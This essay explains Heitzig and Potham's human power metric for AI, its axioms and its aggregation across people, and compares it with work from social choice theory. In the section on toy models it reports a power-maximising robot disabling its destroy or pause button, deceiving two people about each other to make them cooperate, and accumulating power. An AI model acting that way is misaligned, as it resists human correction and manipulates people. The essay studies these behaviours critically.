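Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham developed a measure of attainment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A goal in their theory is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(s, g), the discounted chance that she would attain it from state s if she pursued it:

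- If g already holds, C is 1.
- If the process has ended without g, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the average of C over the states that may come next, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

The *human power metric* combines these chances:

power(s) = log₂ (the sum over possible goals g of C(s, g)^ζ), with ζ > 1

The robot needs a model of how she would act if she had each goal, including her mistakes and what she knows, but it never guesses which goal she has. If the model includes the steps at the bus door, the wheelchair user's C is 0 for every bus. This makes the metric closer to Sen's capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham cite as their inspiration, than to a list of options.

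Raising each chance to the power ζ, when ζ is greater than 1, gives less weight to goals that she is less likely to attain. With ζ = 2, two goals that she can attain for certain add up to 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1 bit. Four goals at a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

The logarithm gives more weight to the loss of an option when a person has few. If a person can achieve each of k goals with certainty and the delay is negligible, their power is log₂ k. Losing one of two goals therefore reduces their power by 1 bit, while losing one of forty reduces it by about 0.04 bits.

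### The axioms

Heitzig and Potham derived much of this from axioms. They require C to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, to be zero exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, and to be 1 when the goal already holds and below 1 otherwise. They also require C to depend smoothly and consistently on its own possible values at the next step. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

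Seven axioms then determine how to combine the chances:

- *Neutrality:* power depends on the chances, not on which goals they belong to.
- *Monotonicity:* raising the chance of any goal raises power, and small changes in the chances never make power jump.
- *Independence:* if a goal has the same chance in two states, that chance does not affect which state gives more power.
- *Unreachable goals:* adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
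- *Reliability:* moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
- *Delay:* multiplying all the chances by the same factor does not change how states rank.
- *Additivity:* if someone's situation consists of two unrelated parts, her power is the sum of her power in each.

The first four axioms imply that power must be an increasing function of a sum, with one term for each goal. The reliability axiom makes large chances count disproportionately, and the delay axiom then makes each term the chance of reaching that goal raised to a power ζ above 1. Additivity makes power the logarithm of the sum. The axioms don't fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With that value, someone who can choose freely among four goals has 2 bits of power, and someone who gets one of the four at random whatever she does has −2 bits.

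Several of these axioms closely match those in Pattanaik and Xu's counting theorem. Neutrality corresponds to indifference between no-choice situations, because a person who can attain only one goal, and can attain it for certain, has log₂ 1 = 0 bits whichever goal it is. Monotonicity corresponds to expansion, and the two independence axioms are similar. For goals that a person can attain for certain, the metric therefore ranks situations by the number of goals.

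Sen's objection about hopping home also applies, unless the designer chooses the goals carefully. If walking home and hopping home are separate goals, a man who can do only one of them has 0 bits either way. If the goal is to be at home, both achieve it, and walking gives him slightly more power because he arrives sooner.

### Which goals are on the list?

With this metric, the problem of deciding what counts as distinct applies to goals instead of options. If each vehicle counts as a separate goal, set A gives the resident log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and set B gives her 1. If the goals are "some bus" and "the train", A gives her 0 bits and B gives her 1. The table shows how much power she loses under each repair. Its last row assumes ζ = 2 and that each line breaks down independently on one day in ten.

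| Possible goals | All four lines | A: three buses | B: red bus and train | Loss from closing the station | Loss from blocking two buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle | 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| "Some bus" and "the train" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same two goals, with breakdowns | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

The last row seems about right, since it protects the train and gives the spare buses some value. But someone has to decide that "some bus" is a goal and "the blue bus" is not. Adding "some bus" to the list of four vehicles is not enough, because A then serves four goals and B only three.

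Heitzig and Potham also warn that a list of goals may contain many variants of one goal and few of another, or mix broad goals with narrow ones, and that someone could manipulate it. One remedy they consider is to make every state in the robot's world model a goal. In the town, each bus then counts as a separate goal again, so the robot closes the station.

They also hope to draw the goals from what language models have learned about people, which would probably produce goals like "get to work" rather than "ride the blue bus". Another suggestion is to weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, and to update the weights as the robot learns. This weighting gives up neutrality and moves the metric towards Arrow's measure, which averages over possible preferences.

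### What a robot would do to raise someone's power

Heitzig and Potham worked out what their robot would do in several toy models, each with only a few states and actions and usually one person.

**Limiting menus.** Suppose the robot chooses how many options k to offer, each serving a different goal. The person makes mistakes, and picks the option she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Her power is greatest when

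k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and gives the person 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 bits for two options and 0.65 for twenty. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

Sparing someone a menu of two hundred items is sensible, but the formula can also justify taking away services. In the town with forty bus lines, a resident with β = 2 who might want any particular line has only 0.02 bits of power. Closing all but six would raise her power by more than one bit, so neither a robot that maximised her power nor one penalised only for reducing it would have a reason to keep the other lines open. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that every extra line adds equally to her chance of boarding the wrong one, whereas real passengers mostly ignore lines they don't use.

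**Asking for confirmation.** Suppose a person tells the robot to do A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 version of the model it asked twice, because the formula left out the delay of the final, successful round. In both versions the robot eventually obeys, since otherwise she could not attain the goal at all.

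*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* uses an example with two buttons and two tasks to show how a robot can give a person more power by making commitments. If the robot simply does one task, the person has 0 bits of power. If it plans to respond to the buttons but does not tell her which button does what, she has to guess, and with ζ = 2 she has −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, she has up to 1 bit. In a more general model with one rational person, committing to the plan it would have followed anyway is at least as good for the robot as any alternative.

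In another model, the robot decides whether its pause button and its destroy button work. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. If the person's power is 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. The more the robot adds to her power, the fewer pauses it allows. By an approximate formula in the same paper, a robot that added 100 bits instead of 10 would disable the button if it expected her to press it in more than about one in a hundred steps.

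Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot resists only when that increases people's power. However, the robot itself estimates this increase, and people may want to destroy it because its estimates are wrong. In the model, the button is pressed with a fixed probability, and a press gives the robot no information about itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for the possibility that it will break down or become corrupted, mainly so that people don't come to depend on it.

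The 2025 paper also considers a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more goal she can attain, but taking it removes nearly all the others. In the worked example, the robot gives her the pill only if it estimates that the chance of her taking it at each step is below about one in a million. A system built to protect people's options may therefore withhold particular options for their own good.

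Other examples are more worrying. In one, a robot opens boxes of switches, some of which only it can read. It gives a person the ones she can use and keeps the rest, which may be most of them, so it gains more power than she does without aiming to. In another, two people would both do fairly well if they cooperated, but if their beliefs about each other are accurate, one of them does badly. The robot scores better by making each believe that the other will not cooperate, because both then cooperate.

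### Simulations, and what remains untested

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and one person on a small grid, with a locked door between the person and a green square. The robot was not told that she wanted to reach the square, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the metric alone. But any measure that counts the cells she can reach would also reward opening the door, so the simulation does not test what distinguishes the power metric from simpler ones. It also used only one layout and a simulated person.

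Heitzig and Potham present their account of how larger systems would behave as a hypothesis. The metric still needs methods that scale to worlds too big for exact calculation, tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings, and independent attempts to make the approach fail. They are particularly concerned that training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or list of goals, leading it to overestimate people's power.

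### Penalising a loss is different from maximising a gain

Once the repair robot has finished its job, a penalty gives it no reason to do anything more. A robot that maximises the resident's power might go on to mend the lift, open a tram line, reorganise her kitchen and stay in the town indefinitely, because there is nearly always some way to raise her score. This is the attraction of maximising, but it also makes errors in the measure more dangerous. A robot that is only penalised for losses gains nothing by installing a board of useless switches, so a measure that overvalues the switches does little harm, whereas a maximising robot has a reason to look for whatever the measure overvalues most.

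For this reason, Heitzig and Potham have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the best one. Their rule makes an action's probability proportional to 2^(β_r × score), where β_r sets how strongly the robot maximises. With β_r = 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. This limits how strongly the robot maximises a faulty measure, but the robot also sometimes takes actions it judges to be bad. Heitzig and Potham note in the 2025 paper that such a robot would have some chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

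The two approaches also give a robot different incentives when people want to switch it off. If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the robot incurs no penalty for letting them, however helpful it has been, although its task may still give it a reason to resist. A robot that maximises human power treats the end of its help as a loss of that power.

Heitzig and Potham describe a middle course, in which the robot helps whoever is currently using it and treats human power as a constraint. An action is permissible only if people's expected long-term power afterwards is at least what it would be if today's level continued forever. This constraint shares a weakness with other measures that use the starting state as a baseline. If a flood is about to cut off the town whatever the robot does, no action may be permissible. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such constraints may be impossible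 to satisfy.

Whether the metric serves as a constraint or a penalty, a check on total power has the same flaw as a plain count of options, because a new ferry can offset the loss of the train. The designer can fix this as relative reachability does, by comparing C separately for each goal and adding up only the decreases.

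## How should freedom be weighed when several people are affected?

The robot's repairs affect a whole town, so it has to combine the losses of many people. What one resident can do often depends on what others choose, so if the robot measures each resident's options separately, those measurements can be wrong even before it adds them up.

### Ten people and one key

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people locked in a room with a single heavy key. Anyone who takes the key to the door can leave, but the door then shuts for good, with the other nine inside. If nobody goes for the key, each of the ten is free to leave, since nothing would stop any one of them, but they are not free to leave together, because only one can get out. Cohen used the case to argue that each worker might be able to escape the working class even though workers could not all escape it together.

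Now suppose the door used to stand open and a robot fitted the lock. A penalty that checks people one at a time compares what each person could do before and after, with the others staying where they are. Each person could be inside or outside before and still can afterwards, so the total is 10 bits both times, 1 bit per person, and the penalty is zero.

Checking the ten people together shows a loss of about 6.5 bits, although checking them individually shows no loss for anyone. The open door allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of people inside and outside, or 10 bits. The lock leaves only 11 combinations, or about 3.5 bits, because either nobody gets out or one of the ten does.

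*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions one such remedy, measuring every group's power by how well its members could attain shared goals together. Ten people form 1,023 groups, and no computer could list all the groups in a town of 500, so a designer would have to pick out the groups that compete for the same scarce thing.

Suppose forty of the town's residents need step-free transport, and the robot closes the station and provides one accessible taxi that can take four of them to work each morning. Each of the forty can get to work if the rest stay at home, so everybody is above the floor if we check one person at a time. But if all forty try, each has a one in ten chance of getting there.

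### Allowing for what others do

A better check would measure each person's options given how other people behave. In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher (2015) does this by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed and identifying what one person, Ann, could then achieve, which he calls her equilibrium menu. If Ann owns a bicycle, she can ride to any place within reach. If she shares it and it is missing a third of the time, each place becomes a lottery, with a two-thirds chance of getting there and a one-third chance of staying at home.

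In Sher's example, when Ann wants the bicycle, somebody else actually wants it at the same moment only one time in six. But it is missing one time in three, because people who expect to need it soon keep it in their rooms. A robot that estimated only how often people's needs clash would therefore overstate Ann's freedom.

Sher's method works for the taxi if all forty residents try to use it, but it doesn't work for Cohen's room, because nobody there goes for the key and so everyone's menu still includes leaving. The method has the same problem with the taxi if thirty-six residents have given up trying to get to work, because the robot will then find a seat for everyone who asks.

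Heitzig and Potham avoid this by averaging other people's behaviour over the goals they might have, whatever they are doing now. Suppose each of the other nine prisoners has an even chance of wanting to leave, and everyone who tries is equally likely to get the key. A prisoner who tries to leave then succeeds about 20% of the time, down from 100% without the lock, so adding the lock would incur a penalty.

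### When other people gain options

Someone's situation can also change when other people gain options and hers stay the same. *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting* (Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, 1996) extended the ranking of opportunity sets to such cases. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that opportunity sets are the wrong thing to rank there. He imagines a man who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt in it. The man may still walk there, but now he might be shot. By contrast, in a country that allows only traditional medicine, a law that lets doctors practise modern medicine helps patients without giving them any new options.

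Bervoets compares *game forms* instead. A game form lists everybody's options and the outcome of every combination of choices, but not the other people's preferences. He studies two rules a person could use to rank game forms. The Max rule ranks them by the best outcome that could happen to her, and the MaxMin rule ranks them by the best outcome she can guarantee, whatever the others do.

His example is a non-smoker who is glad for others to smoke a little but can't enjoy a meal in thick smoke. One town has only a non-smoking restaurant, and another has only a restaurant with a smoking area. Max ranks the restaurant with the smoking area higher because the other diners might smoke lightly, while MaxMin ranks the non-smoking restaurant higher because they might smoke heavily.

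Max ranks the locked room equal to the open one for a prisoner who wants to leave Cohen's room. MaxMin ranks it lower unless she is certain to reach the key first. But MaxMin is too pessimistic for ordinary life, since no driver can guarantee getting to work if everyone else might block the road. Bervoets finds MaxMin more acceptable, but criticises both rules for judging a whole situation by one outcome and for treating other people's options as always helpful or always harmful. Both rules also need the person's preferences, which the robot doesn't know.

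*An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) ranks game forms by how predictable their outcomes are, without using preferences. One of its rules counts the possible outcomes of the person's most predictable option, with fewer being better. This rule would not protect the residents who need the taxi, because staying at home is perfectly predictable whatever the robot does. Bervoets regards predictability as only one part of freedom.

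### Does a market solve the problem?

Prices are a common way to decide who gets scarce things. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem of Sen's on freedom in competitive markets, but it gives only limited support for using prices, because it ranks budgets by set inclusion. If Ann gains a thousand baskets of goods and loses one that she would never buy, this doesn't count as a gain in freedom.

The theorem is an analogue, for freedom, of the first welfare theorem, a standard result about people's preferences. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the assumptions of the standard result, including complete markets, buyers and sellers who cannot influence prices, and no unpriced effects on other people. A robot that closes a station without paying the passengers has an unpriced effect on them, so the theorem does not justify the robot's choice.

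Sen's result also doesn't cover how freedom is distributed. A market can pass the test when one family can afford nearly everything and the rest can afford very little. And a budget describes only one person's options at a time. Ten families may each be able to afford the only house by the river, but only one can buy it.

### Three ways of adding up

Suppose the robot has a sound estimate of each person's power, measured in bits by the human power metric. The wheelchair user and each of her neighbours can reach two places, home and work, which gives each of them 1 bit. If the robot closes the station, it can spend the savings on a bus that takes the neighbours to more places. But the bus has steps, so the wheelchair user will be able to reach only her home, which gives her 0 bits.

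The simplest rule is to add up everyone's bits. If closing the station lets a single neighbour reach eight places, he gains 2 bits and she loses 1, so the robot closes it.

Rawls's *difference principle* allows inequalities in income and power only if they benefit the worst-off group. He meant it for a society's main institutions, but a robot could follow a similar rule by choosing the action that leaves the worst-off person with the most power. It would keep the station open however much the neighbours would gain from closing it. It would also refuse to take a hundredth of a bit of power from her, even to double the number of places everyone else could reach.

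Heitzig and Potham's formula lies between these two rules:

P = −log₂ (the sum over people h of 2^(−ξ · Iₕ))

Here Iₕ is person h's power in bits, and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Someone who can attain n goals for certain adds 1/n^ξ to the sum. With ξ = 2, a person who can attain one goal adds 1, a person who can attain two adds 1/4, and a person who can attain four adds 1/16. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the people with the fewest options affect P most.

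Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they do for individual power. P must not depend on who has which amount of power. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect how those situations compare, and adding an all-powerful person must change nothing. Shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as the stronger one does not end up below the other. Simply adding up everyone's power in bits fails this last condition, because such a shift leaves the total unchanged.

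### The last bit of choice

The formula puts a limit on what the neighbours' gains can justify. Suppose the wheelchair user and k neighbours each have 1 bit. Before the closure, the sum is

(k + 1) · 2^(−ξ)

Afterwards she has 0 bits and contributes 1 to the sum by herself. The neighbours' terms shrink as they gain power but never reach zero, so the new sum is always above 1. If the old sum was 1 or less, the closure must lower P. That is the case whenever

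k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 2, no gain to three neighbours can make up for taking her last bit. With four neighbours, the sum before the closure is 1.25, and the closure raises P if each neighbour can then reach more than four places.

| Neighbours who gain | Places each can reach afterwards | Adding up bits | Worst-off first | Formula with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Close | Keep open | Keep open |
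| 3 | 1,000 | Close | Keep open | Keep open |
| 4 | 3 | Close | Keep open | Keep open |
| 4 | 5 | Close | Keep open | Close |
| 100 | 3 | Close | Keep open | Close |

The designer needs to set ξ to about 20 to protect her against any gain to a million others. At that value, the formula almost always puts the worst-off person first. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their axioms may seem to demand extreme inequality aversion, and defend them by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

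But the formula gives weaker protection than a right would. The limit of three assumes that the neighbours already have 1 bit. If a single neighbour is stranded at home with 0 bits, a robot using ξ = 2 will strand the wheelchair user so that the neighbour can reach three places, because the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.11. A floor on each person's mobility, set relative to what it would have been without the robot's action, forbids this.

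### Can we compare one person's freedom with another's?

All three rules assume that a bit for one person equals a bit for another. Heitzig and Potham point out that their measure of goal attainment always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by wanting something intensely. However, a person's bits depend on how finely the robot's list describes her goals. With ξ = 2, splitting each of her goals into two cuts her contribution to the sum to a quarter, so she appears to need less protection. The designer should at least describe everybody's goals with the same list.

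*The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (Ok and Kranich, 1995) compares how equally opportunities are divided between two people. For simplicity, it assumes that both people rank sets of options in the same way. An equalising transfer of income takes money from one person and gives it to another. The paper's equalising transfer instead copies an option from the better-off person's set into the worse-off person's, and the better-off person keeps it. The right to vote can be copied in this way, but the key in Cohen's room can't, because only one person can use it.

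Even copying an option from one person to another can fail to reduce inequality. Suppose people rank opportunity sets by size and break ties by the best option. Ann has only the best option, and Ben has the second and third best, so Ben's set ranks higher. If Ann receives either of Ben's options, she overtakes him, and Ok and Kranich don't allow transfers that do this. No transfer can therefore reduce the inequality between them, which Ok and Kranich find very troubling.

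Sher adds that even a measure based entirely on people's preferences needs a value judgement about how to combine different people's interests. A measure that also gives options intrinsic value can rate a change as worse even when everybody wants it. If nobody in the town would ever criticise the council, everyone might gladly give up the right to do so for a small tax cut, but the measure could still count the trade as a loss.

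### Equal weight and unequal needs

Heitzig and Potham's rule that it doesn't matter who has which amount of power seems fair, but people need different amounts of help to reach the same level. Suppose a robot has £60 a week of travel money to divide. Each £10 gives a neighbour one bit of power, but a wheelchair user needs £50 for one bit because she depends on accessible taxis.

- Adding up bits gives the neighbour all £60, because his bits are cheaper.
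- Putting the worst-off first gives her £50 and him £10, so that each has 1 bit.
- The formula with ξ = 2 gives her about £40 and him about £20, which leaves her with 0.8 bits and him with nearly 2.

The formula directs more money to her, but it also accounts for how expensive her bits are and stops well short of equality. A larger ξ narrows the gap.

Bits also leave out how much each goal matters. Someone who can reach home and a dialysis clinic has the same power as someone who can reach home and a cinema. Losing access to the second place reduces each person's power by 1 bit, so any of these rules would count the two losses equally. A designer who wants to protect access to the clinic has to give that goal more weight or require a minimum level of access to it.

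### Who is on the list of people?

The designer must decide whose freedom counts before adding anything up. A repair can affect visitors, people in the next town and children who can't yet travel alone, and if the designer leaves any of them out, the harm to them won't be counted.

Perrier makes the choice of who counts an explicit part of his economic model. Humans count by default. An artificial system counts only if someone assigns it that status, however good it is at pursuing goals. An AI assistant that books journeys for a resident is a delegate, so its choices matter through their effect on her. Perrier warns that an outcome may be efficient under one assignment and not under another. The formula's result also depends on the assignment. When ξ = 2, gains to four others can outweigh the wheelchair user's last bit, so counting a few delivery robots as people could be enough to close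 the station.

The number of people also affects P, and Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise questions of population ethics. If four residents can each attain two goals, the sum is 1 and P is 0. If a fifth person who can also attain two goals moves to the town, the sum rises to 1.25 and P falls to −0.32, although nobody has lost anything. A robot that maximised P would therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out. The designer of a side-effect penalty can avoid this by comparing the same people in the baseline and in the actual state, including anyone the robot's actions drive away.
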